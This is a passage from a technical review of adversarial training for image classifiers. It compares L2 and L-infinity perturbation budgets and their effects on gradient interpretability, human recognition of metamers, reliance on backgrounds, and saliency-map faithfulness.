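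| adversarial, L2 0.5 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

All the gradient-trained networks became fairly robust. When Ganz and colleagues strengthened the gradient term, images with large changes looked more like the target class, and the networks became more robust. This supports a two-way link between robustness and this resemblance to the target class.

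Pointing gradients towards a single image per class gave most of the robustness, even though the direction towards one arbitrary picture of a truck is a poor model of how a person would turn a given cat into a truck. Perhaps any smooth, consistent target discourages the noisy gradients that attacks exploit, whether or not people would find it meaningful. The experiment shows that controlling the direction of gradients can produce robustness, but it gives less reason to think that human-like gradients are especially effective.

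Alignment also lowered accuracy. The network trained on diffusion gradients was 15 points less accurate than the standard one and 8 points less accurate than the L2-trained one. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, the same alignment term instead raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%. But transformers do poorly when trained from scratch on a dataset this small, and the term may have helped simply by regularizing them.

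Adding the gradient term to L2 training at ε = 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points under L2 and 3.9 under L-infinity. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 8.2 points in the ResNet-18s of Boreiko and colleagues. The term might therefore improve gradients with less loss of clean accuracy than a larger ε, though the gradients it produces resemble a diffusion model's because the network was trained to produce that resemblance.

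### When the budget is large enough to change the label

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the budget is too large for this to hold. The network learns to keep its answer even when the object has changed, which they call excessive invariance.

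Researchers tested this on MNIST, where networks can resist very large changes. They used an automated method to search for the smallest change that would turn one digit into another, with slightly rotated or shifted digits from the dataset as templates. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label.

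| L-infinity budget | Automated changes that succeeded (%) | Hand-made changes that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

One published network was mathematically proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of digits for any change up to 0.4. On the hand-made digits at that budget, it agreed with people 12% of the time, so the proof, although correct, guaranteed some answers that people would call wrong.

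Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people about the altered digits. Even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than a standard network did, so the effect has no clear threshold.

In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 do not affect that count much. A person would hardly use it to recognize an 8. A large budget can therefore push a network towards features that are very stable but foreign to people. This contradicts the usual hope that training a network to ignore changes people ignore will make it rely on the features people use.

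No simple distance makes every label-preserving change smaller than every label-changing one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that does is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was invisible. A distance of 19 is well above the usual ImageNet budgets of 3 to 5, but replacing a small object would require a smaller change.

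Under L-infinity, photographs reach the limit, where an attack changes the true class, at a smaller radius. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack of 16/255. At 32/255, many attacked images change class. Ordinary adversarial training still trains the network to give the original label. When they doubled the PGD training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. Robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%, but at 8/255 it fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.2%.

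An attack's effect on an image depends on its source as well as its size. Attacks of 16/255 that did not follow a robust network's gradients left the frog looking like a frog. A robust network's gradients point towards other classes, so the attacks used in training become more meaningful as the network's gradients become more readable. At a large budget, training penalizes the network for responding to the features that made its gradients readable, which may be one reason alignment eventually falls.

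Addepalli and colleagues reduce the conflict by changing the training target. Late in training, for half of the batches, the network learns to match a mixture of its own predictions for the original image and for a more heavily attacked version, instead of giving the attacked image the same answer as the original. For the other half, they add an LPIPS penalty so that the attack keeps the object intact. LPIPS could distinguish attacks that keep the object intact from those that change it when computed with a robust network, but not with a standard AlexNet.

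Treating changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as invisible is probably too generous, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of strongly attacked images at that budget no longer fit their label. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) suggests a similar problem for L2. It used robust ResNet-50s to design small changes to photographs that strongly altered the category people saw, by about 90% in one test. Changes designed with standard networks did not have this effect. So even a modest budget can contain some label-changing images, and a robust network's gradients are good at finding them.

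### The case for and against a small L2 budget

Whether a radius is small depends on the dataset. An L2 budget of 0.5 is standard on CIFAR-10, but on full-size ImageNet images it gives much weaker training, equivalent to a budget of only about 0.07 on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, there is a fairly good case for keeping the L2 budget at 0.5 or below. In work by Boreiko and colleagues, counterfactual images for ResNet-18s trained at budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 scored about the same, while clean accuracy fell with each increase.

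Less evidence supports L2 budgets well below 0.5. Aggarwal and colleagues saw readable CIFAR-10 gradients at an L-infinity budget of 1/255. Every change this budget allows also fits within an L2 budget of 0.22, so a network trained at that L2 budget has to resist all the same attacks and more. Its gradients would plausibly be readable too, but the two norms shape gradients differently, and the published pictures are not from L2-trained networks.

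For ImageNet, the evidence conflicts on whether a small or large budget is better. An L2 budget of 0.5 reduces clean accuracy much less than a budget of 3. Small budgets also did best on most transfer tasks and, for networks trained with L2, on bird localization. But the gradients of the ImageNet ResNet-18s came closer to a diffusion model's score as the budget grew, and stronger smoothing gave more coherent objects. The results favouring small budgets mostly concern how useful the features are for a task, while those favouring large budgets concern how the gradients and pictures look. Both could be right, in which case a small budget keeps more of the detail a classifier needs and a larger one gives cleaner pictures with less detail.

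Newer work has not settled how to choose the radius. The 2026 sweep by Lunk and colleagues covers many budgets, but it measures sparsity, which rises with the L-infinity budget and hardly changes with the L2 budget, so it can't guide the choice of ε under L2. Bhusal and colleagues tested one small L-infinity budget, 1/255 on ImageNette, where the Gini index of the gradients rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. Their network also lost an unusual amount of accuracy, so the result may reflect the training more than the small budget.

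There seems to be no published study, through 2026, that scores feature visualizations of single units across a range of L2 budgets. Salman and colleagues' L2-trained ResNet-50s would be enough for one. It would visualize the same number of randomly chosen units from each network, with identical optimizer settings, and ask people to name what they see. The results would show the smallest budget at which people can name the features and whether they find it easier at 3 than at 0.5.

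## How to check the features with people and inside the network

A picture may be recognizable because it reflects a feature the network uses, because of the procedure that drew it, or because the viewer already knows what to look for. Experiments with people control for the viewer's expectations. Participants see an image briefly, without knowing which network produced it, and pick a category from a list. Researchers can then compare their answers with chance and across networks. These experiments cover only a few norms and budgets, so they show more about how robust networks differ from standard ones than about which norm or budget to choose.

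### Image changes that alter what people see

If a robust network relies on the features people use, an image change that switches its answer should often switch a person's answer too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* tests this with 119 online participants and nine animal categories, such as "dog", "frog" and "crab". The researchers used four ResNet-50s to guide the changes, one standard and three trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They separately limited each change's L2 length, from 0.1 up to 50. For scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people's answers withstand random noise up to a length of about 30.

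In the harder version of the task, each change was designed to make participants choose one particular wrong category. Participants saw the altered image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among the nine categories. With changes of length 30, they picked the intended category about 60% of the time when the guiding network had a training budget of 3 or 10, compared with 11% by chance. Neither the standard network's changes nor blending in part of a photograph from the intended category within the same limit had this effect.

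The researchers also estimated how long a change had to be before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time.

| Source of the change | L2 length needed |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2 training budget 3 | 9 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training budget 10 | 11 |
| Blending with a photograph of the intended category | 47 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training budget 1 | 196 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | not reached |

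The paper says its search for this threshold ended at 30, which conflicts with the figures of 47 and 196. It is safer to read those two as "much larger". The ranking agrees with the simpler test, in which a change only had to make people abandon the correct category. In that test, changes of a given length were also most effective when they came from the network trained at 3.

This is direct human evidence about the L2 budget on full-size images, and it counts against a budget of 1 for this purpose. It doesn't show which budget is best, because the experiment tested only 1, 3 and 10. The training attacks also differed, with seven steps at the two smaller budgets and ten at the largest. The result at 1 may have been weak because the image changes were many times larger than those the network had trained against, so the optimizer could still find changes that affected the network's output but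 that people ignore.

L-infinity-trained networks were significantly worse than L2-trained ones at steering people towards a chosen category. However, the paper gives neither the networks' perturbation budgets nor their scores, so milder or harsher training could explain the gap. Switching the limit on the image change from L2 to L-infinity mattered less. The effects looked comparable, though the L2 images looked slightly cleaner.

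A forced choice can make features seem clearer than they are, because a faint hint of a fish is enough for people to choose "fish" if the other options fit even less well. When the optimizer started from random noise, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, more often than when it started from a photograph, even though the images for some categories were often unconvincing.

### What a network ignores

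The steering experiment tests which image changes affect a network's answer. Metamers, which are different images that produce the same activations in one layer, reveal changes that leave the answer the same. In a feedforward network, all later layers produce the same output for both images, so the network has discarded whatever distinguishes them. If a person recognizes a dog in one image and sees only noise in the other, the network has discarded information that the person uses to recognize the dog.

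Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this procedure:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations A in the chosen layer.
2. Start a new image from grey noise and record its activations A′ in the same layer.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖. This takes 24,000 steps, with a maximum L2 step length that starts at 1 and halves every 3,000 steps.
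4. Keep the image only if its activations match the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of photographs match each other, and if the network puts both in the same class.

Engstrom and colleagues had recovered images from representations in much the same way, but Feather and colleagues added a strict test for a successful match and asked people what they saw. They made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Each participant saw one version of each photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then picked one of the 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%.

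Metamers from the early layers of standard networks looked much like the originals. People recognized metamers less often with each later layer and were near chance by the last, although the networks still classified them as easily as photographs. People's mistakes on the last layer's metamers had no reliable pattern, so they were not consistently seeing some other object. The decline also appeared in networks trained on much larger image collections and in networks trained without labels.

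The robust networks included three ResNet-50s, trained with perturbation budgets of L2 3, L-infinity 4/255 and L-infinity 8/255, and two AlexNets, trained with L2 1 and L-infinity 8/255. People recognized each robust network's metamers more often than those of the matching standard network. Recognition still declined for metamers from the late layers and stayed below that of photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size gave no comparable benefit, so the improvement depends on the perturbations being adversarial.

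The choice of norm seems to have made little difference in a pilot with ten people, in which Feather and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained with an L2 budget of 3 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The difference between the two networks in how recognition changed with depth had a partial η² of 0.10, where partial η² is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for. The overall difference between robust and standard networks had a partial η² above 0.85. This comparison is rough because the two figures describe different kinds of effect. The two robust networks probably also differ in clean accuracy, since Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s at the same settings differ by 8.3 points. At most, the pilot suggests that choosing between these two settings matters much less than whether the network is adversarially trained at all.

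Feather and colleagues also tested networks that recognize spoken words. In one architecture, attacking the sound wave during training made metamers more recognizable at an L2 budget of 0.5, but not detectably at 1 (p = 0.59). At both budgets, metamers were more recognizable when the training attacks instead changed the cochleagram, a representation of the sound's frequencies over time that resembles the output of the inner ear. The budgets are not equivalent, because they limit different quantities in the sound wave and the cochleagram. Still, the result gives some support to the idea behind perceptual metrics, that it matters where a change is measured, although images may not behave the same way.

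Choosing the most robust network available does not reliably produce recognizable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks from RobustBench, robustness and the recognizability of final-layer metamers had a correlation of only 0.31 (p = 0.099), though there may still be a modest relationship. This comparison provides little evidence about the budget, because RobustBench's ImageNet list covers only L-infinity at 4/255, so the networks presumably differed mostly in architecture and training recipe.

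Failing the metamer test is more informative than passing it. A network that only copied its input would pass, since its metamers would be identical to the photographs, but it would have learned no features.

### Images at the limit of what a class output tolerates

Metamers produce nearly the same activations as the original photograph in the layer used to generate them. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched instead for images that differ as much as possible from the original in a chosen layer but excite the same class output about equally. Their method uses an evolutionary search, so it doesn't need gradients. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and the search keeps the lists that work best and varies them.

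Researchers compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at an L2 budget of 3. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and maximizing it in a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people each classified 540 images into 12 categories, seeing each image for 50 milliseconds. Some of the images were ordinary visualizations, made to activate a class output as strongly as possible. People recognized the robust network's visualizations about as well as photographs, and did much worse on the standard network's. These results add a measure of human recognition to the evidence from the 2019 pictures, at least for whole classes and at ε = 3.

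The results for the tolerated images were less favourable to L2 training. People found the robust network's images more recognizable than the standard network's at every depth, but the gap shrank in the deeper layers. The robust network's images became harder to recognize with depth, while the standard network's deep-layer images were its easiest to recognize. The abstract's conclusion that L2 training "fails to increase the interpretability of high-level invariances" overstates the result, since people still found the robust network's images more recognizable even in the deep layer.

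Tausani and colleagues also had six standard and six L2-trained networks classify the tolerated images, along with metamers of the same photographs. Each cell gives the accuracy of the standard networks first, then that of the L2-trained networks.

| Image and source network | Pixels (%) | Middle layer (%) | Deep layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamer, standard | 99.9, 98.9 | 93.9, 88.3 | 31.0, 12.1 |
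| Metamer, L2 3 | 99.8, 98.9 | 99.7, 98.5 | 99.4, 99.0 |
| Tolerated image, standard | 39.7, 22.4 | 47.6, 25.6 | 77.9, 63.6 |
| Tolerated image, L2 3 | 84.3, 93.6 | 72.2, 85.7 | 72.1, 88.8 |

Metamers and tolerated images lead to opposite conclusions about depth. In the deep layer, the robust network's metamers were a distance of about 8 from the originals and its tolerated images about 406, compared with 239 between two photographs of the same class. These deep features therefore look good close to a photograph and worse far from one, and a reader who has only seen images near photographs could easily overrate them.

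The standard network's rows may be misleading. Its deep-layer metamers were at a distance of 357 from the originals, nearly as far as other photographs of the same class (385), so the optimizer may have largely failed to match the activations. The generator used for the tolerated images learned from natural images, so it acts as an image prior and probably makes the standard network look better than it otherwise would.

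### Using other networks as judges

Feather and colleagues studied 219 layers from many image networks and found that people tended to recognize metamers from the same layers as other networks did. Networks are therefore an easy way to screen images before an experiment with people. They are less suitable for comparing training norms, because the networks used to recognize the images were also trained with particular norms.

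Tausani and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their search on a ResNet-50 trained at L-infinity 4/255. Judge networks trained under L-infinity recognized its deep-layer images at least as well as its pixel-level ones, without the decline seen under L2. They take this to mean that L-infinity training produces more interpretable invariances overall. But L-infinity-trained judges scored the L-infinity images, L2-trained judges scored the L2 images, and no people saw the L-infinity images. Networks trained against the same kind of attack may respond to images in similar ways that people don't. A better test would show both sets of images to the same people.

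Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to make metamers that do not reflect the peculiarities of any single network. Their optimizer takes ten steps to match a photograph's activations in one network, then moves to the next, cycling through the networks for 40,000 steps in total. The resulting metamer has to match the photograph's activations in several networks at once. About 25 networks that were not used to make the metamers then classified them.

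For a group of convolutional networks, both standard and robust, the judges could still recognize metamers from layers 80% of the way through each network. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to get recognizable images from deep layers. The robust networks' metamers looked clearer, almost like reconstructions of the photograph, but had a checkerboard pattern in bright areas such as the sky. Robust vision transformers produced metamers that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified.

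The experiment by Lukas and colleagues can't show which norm or budget to choose, because its robust convolutional networks all had L-infinity training, at 4/255 for two of them and 8/255 for an AlexNet. It also had no human participants, and its judges can misclassify an image that a person would find easy.

### Simpler explanations for clearer features

Adversarial training might make metamers easier to recognize for a simple reason, such as removing fine detail. Feather and colleagues tested this by adding a smoothness penalty when they generated metamers from a standard AlexNet. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognize, but those generated without it from an adversarially trained AlexNet were easier still, so smoothing reproduces only part of the effect.

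Another candidate is texture, which standard networks, unlike people, tend to rely on more than shape when classifying objects. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which texture is a poor guide to the class, makes networks rely more on shape. Yet a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained this way had metamers that were no more recognizable to people than those of standard networks. Relying on shape may be useful, but a network can do so and still ignore much of what people need to recognize an object, so measuring shape bias does not replace showing people the images.

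A network's architecture also affects its features. Many convolutional networks skip positions between layers without first blurring the activations, which lets fine patterns appear as coarse ones, much as a striped shirt can shimmer on video. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One blurs before it skips, while the other starts with fixed edge filters, modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain, and was trained with noise added to the filters' responses. The two were about equally robust to small attacks, and both were more robust than a standard AlexNet, but the blurring network had much more recognizable metamers, with the largest improvement in its intermediate layers. Changing the architecture, as well as choosing the budget well, could therefore help researchers study intermediate features.

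Most of these tests examine a whole layer or class output. Tausani and colleagues also applied their search to 50 single units in a middle layer and 50 in a deep layer of each ResNet-50. They counted a search as successful when at least 90% of the current candidate images excited the unit as strongly as the most effective of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Middle-layer searches that succeeded (%) | Deep-layer searches that succeeded (%) |
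|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2 | 27.4 |
| L2 3 | 87.8 | 89.4 |

The generator produces fairly natural images. These may be enough to strongly activate deep units in the robust network, while many deep units in the standard network may respond best to patterns the generator can't produce. Units might also differ in how strongly they respond to the photograph that excites them most, which would make some targets harder to reach than others. The experiment used only one norm and one budget, and nobody asked people to name what these units respond to.

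### When features share the same units

Even a clear visualization can hide that a unit responds to several kinds of features, like the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from a representation of 512 numbers. When features outnumber dimensions, some must point in partly overlapping directions, so activating one slightly changes the measured values of the others.

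Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents feature A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (−0.6, 0.8). An attacker wants to raise the score for B relative to the score for A. Increasing B by a small amount raises the difference by that amount. Increasing C by the same amount raises it 1.4 times as much, because C adds 0.8 to B's score and takes 0.6 from A's. The most effective change to a single feature is therefore to increase C, even though C has nothing to do with either class.

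In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) show that real attacks exploit such overlaps. They trained small linear networks in which every input value counts as evidence for one class, and made the hidden layer too narrow to give each class its own dimension. They could then calculate the best L2 attack from the overlaps and compare its direction with the direction of the attack that PGD found.

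| Classes | Hidden dimensions | Cosine similarity of PGD and the calculated attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Random directions scored about 0. As separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues found the same kind of structure in attacks on vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, so a network without overlapping features could still be easy to fool.

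In the linear model, the norm determines how much an overlap helps the attack. With only A and B, the best attack of size ε raises the difference between the scores by 1.41ε under L2 and 2ε under L-infinity. Adding C increases these gains to 1.99ε and 3.4ε. The norms differ much more when there are many weak overlaps. If 100 unrelated features each shift the difference by 0.1 per unit of change, the L2 gain rises from 1.41ε to only 1.73ε, but the L-infinity gain rises from 2ε to 12ε, because an L-infinity attack can change all 100 features by the full ε.

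By this arithmetic, L-infinity training should push a network harder than L2 training to remove many slight overlaps between features, and a larger budget should increase the pressure under either norm. The network could respond by separating its features more cleanly or by representing fewer of them. Both might look like an improvement to a person reading the visualizations, but a network that represents fewer features has lost information. To distinguish the two responses in networks trained at different budgets, one would have to measure how much the features overlap and count how many can still be read from a layer.

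## When readable features mislead

A feature that people recognize easily can still mislead them about how a network works. A network may have a clear picture of a dog, yet its answer may depend largely on the lawn behind the dog. Its gradients may also trace the dog because they reflect what photographs of dogs look like rather than how the network classifies them. Some kinds of adversarial training increase this reliance on the background, and researchers disagree about how well the gradients of robust networks explain their decisions.

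### Why some budgets favour backgrounds

A spurious feature often appears with a class in the training images without being part of the object, as water does with ducks. A core feature, such as a duck's bill, is part of the object. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that L1 and L2 adversarial training encourages reliance on spurious features, though one might expect the opposite.

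If a model relies only on core features, an L2 attack can use its whole budget on them. If the model also gives weight to spurious features, the attack has to divide its budget and does less damage. An L-infinity attack can change every feature by the full ε at once, so spreading the weight gives no protection.

Suppose a core and a spurious feature both equal the label, +1 or −1, in every training image. A linear model then predicts the label exactly if its two weights add up to 1. The table shows how far an attack of size 1 can move the output. In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large (+3 or −3), so a weight of a third on that feature alone is enough to predict the label.

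| Weights (core, spurious) | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Large spurious feature only (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under L1 and L2 training, a model does better by splitting its weight between the core and spurious features than by using the core feature alone. Under L-infinity training, the two options do equally well, and using the core feature alone would do better if the spurious one were even slightly less reliable. But when the spurious feature is larger, L-infinity training also favors using it, because an attack of a given size hardly affects it.

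Moayeri and colleagues prove a more general version for linear regression with normally distributed features. If σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error and ‖θ‖* the dual norm of the weights, the average squared error under attack is

0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖*)²

with the constants rounded. At ε = 0 this is just σ², and the best weights ignore the spurious features. As ε grows, it becomes worth accepting some extra error to make ‖θ‖* smaller. In a model with two core and three spurious features, the spurious share of the squared weights rose with the budget under L1 and L2. Under L-infinity it rose only when the researchers scaled the spurious features up. The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which is a fair description of an object and its background but not of an object and its colour.

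A large spurious feature can also help a network withstand attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images of five classes red and most images of the other five green, then trained standard ResNet-18s. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain on unattacked images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attack within that budget could hardly remove it.

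### Tests with swapped backgrounds

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty of the ImageNet networks released by Salman and colleagues. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained with five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. When the L2 and L-infinity networks are paired in order of budget, the L2 network is slightly more accurate in nine of the ten pairs. So if the L2 networks rely more on backgrounds, lower accuracy can't be the reason.

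Two of the tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, has one set of images with backgrounds from the same class and another with backgrounds from random classes. Waterbirds combines land and water birds with land and water scenes, and the scene matches the bird in 95% of the training images. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained only a new final layer on each network's representation. In both tests, the gap is the accuracy a network loses when the background no longer matches the object.

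| Test | L2 networks with a larger gap than the standard network | L-infinity networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds cost the L2-trained ResNet-50 with ε = 5 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

The gaps grew almost steadily with ε. This is a reason to prefer a small L2 budget, in addition to its higher clean accuracy, but a small budget does not remove the problem. All ten L2 networks had larger gaps on Waterbirds, including the two with a budget of 0.25. The test did not include the networks with L2 budgets of 0.1 or less.

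Adding noise to different parts of an image gave a similar result, with one exception. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, larger budgets made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background under both L2 and L-infinity. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this happened only under L2. Moayeri and colleagues suspect the size of the spurious features explains the difference. With 1,000 classes, a small change to the background may be enough to make it match another class, so backgrounds give less protection against an L-infinity attack.

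The comparison between robust and standard networks is less certain than the comparison between norms. Earlier studies cited in *Corner Cases* (2025) report that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds, and that training data affects reliance on spurious features more than the training method does. Robust networks are less accurate, so some of their larger gaps might appear in any network with equally low accuracy.

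Moayeri and colleagues partly address this with two other test sets. On images with blur, noise or similar damage, networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Robust networks lost more than that on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint. A better control would be a standard ResNet-50 with only 56% accuracy, the same as the network trained at ε = 5.

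The paper also found that some double-width ResNet-50s trained with L-infinity perturbations had smaller background gaps than the standard network. The theory's linear model can explain why L-infinity training might not increase reliance on backgrounds, but not why it would reduce it.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The study trained linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature matched the label and how easy each feature was to read. When the match was only moderately reliable, L-infinity attacks on the training data made the classifier rely less on the spurious feature. When the match was very reliable, they did so only if the core feature was easier to read. L2 attacks gave no consistent improvement.

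The earlier rule for a single training step, that an L-infinity attack subtracts ε from each feature's average agreement with the label, gives a rough idea of why. If a core feature has an agreement of 1 and a spurious one matches the label 70% of the time, the spurious feature's agreement is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the agreements drop to 0.9 and 0.3, so the spurious feature's strength relative to the core feature falls from 40% to 33%. An L2 attack that moves each feature in proportion to its agreement leaves the ratio at 40%.

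Wang and colleagues derived their results for a simplified procedure that attacks the training data once, using a classifier trained on clean data. Full adversarial training gave matching results, but only on the same artificial data. Nobody knows how easy real backgrounds are to read compared with the objects in front of them, so the theory can't yet predict which ImageNet networks will improve.

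A saliency map that highlights the object does not show that the background is unimportant. In the bird experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, saliency maps from adversarially trained networks located the bird much better than those from a standard network. On Waterbirds, which uses birds from the same photo collection, every L2-trained network depended more on the background. The results don't contradict each other, because the networks and tasks differ. Swapping the background and checking whether the predictions change would test whether it matters.

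### Do clear gradients describe the decision?

A map's sharpness alone is poor evidence that it describes the network's decision. Kim and colleagues point to two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. Both produce sharp maps, but according to a theoretical analysis, they partly recover the input image regardless of the network's decision.

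Their own test removed pixels from CIFAR-10 images in the order given by the gradient and trained new networks on the result. The rankings improved as the perturbation budget used in adversarial training grew, under both L2 and L-infinity, except that the plain gradients of L2-trained networks did not follow this trend in identifying the least important pixels. The gradients also became less informative, almost steadily, as clean accuracy rose. The networks were small, and even the standard one was right only 73.6% of the time.

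*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced the DiffROAR score. To compute it, they rank each image's pixels by gradient size, train one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels, and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for telling the classes apart than those with the smallest.

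Networks trained under either norm had positive scores, and larger budgets raised those scores on all four datasets tested. Standard networks did not always fail, since a simple one also had a positive score on photographs of house numbers, though it was lower than the scores of its robust counterparts.

Real photographs don't come with a record of which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which this is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked vertically. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is equally likely to be in either position. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those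 of L2-trained networks highlighted only the digit.

When the digit was always on top, the standard gradients highlighted it and ignored the pattern, so they were not simply noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that a standard network's gradient also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They call this feature leakage and prove that it can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their model, an informative signal appears in one of several positions, and the gradient is equally large at all of them. In an experiment with five possible positions, a network trained against L-infinity changes of 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal.

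This experiment is the best evidence that robust gradients are more faithful, because the right answer was known in advance. However, the pattern of lines carried no information about the class, whereas most backgrounds in photographs do. The experiment shows that robust gradients can ignore an irrelevant region, but not how they treat a background the network uses.

### Weaknesses of pixel-removal tests

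The results on photographs depend on training new networks, which causes two problems. One is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a ranking removes exactly the pixels of a horse, the new network can learn to recognize the horse-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leak can distort scores badly. Robust gradients follow outlines more closely than standard ones, so the leak probably affects them more. It would make robust gradients look worse when the test removes the top-ranked pixels and could make them look better when the test keeps those pixels.

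A correction called ROAD fills the gaps with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, which makes them hard to see. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), this stops a network from using the mask to predict the class. But in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), processing the maps without any information about the network, such as by blurring them, still changed the scores with ROAD. This matters when comparing norms because L2 training gives smoother gradients than L-infinity training.

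The other problem is that the original network may not use the class information that a new network finds in the pixels. Shah and colleagues assume that networks with the same architecture learn similar things, which is doubtful when the original was trained adversarially and the new one was not. When they repeated the test without training new networks, they found broadly the same pattern, but it varied more between architectures.

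In a 2026 test using ROAD, Bhusal and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. The table shows how well each map identified the pixels that drive predictions. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, L-infinity | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
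| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training hardly improved the plain gradients, and only CIFAR-10 showed any gain. Integrated gradients improved on two of the three datasets. The study included no L2-trained networks and its ImageNette network was weak, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results, but it suggests that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the test.

People's opinions changed far more than the scores. The students in the same study, who saw plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, also rated how far each map made them trust the network's classification. The average rose from 2.02 for standard networks to 3.08 for L-infinity-trained ones, even though the L-infinity-trained networks were about ten points less accurate on both datasets. The students judged one map at a time and didn't see the accuracies, but clearer maps evidently made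 them more willing to trust a less accurate classifier.

### Gradients that reflect the images

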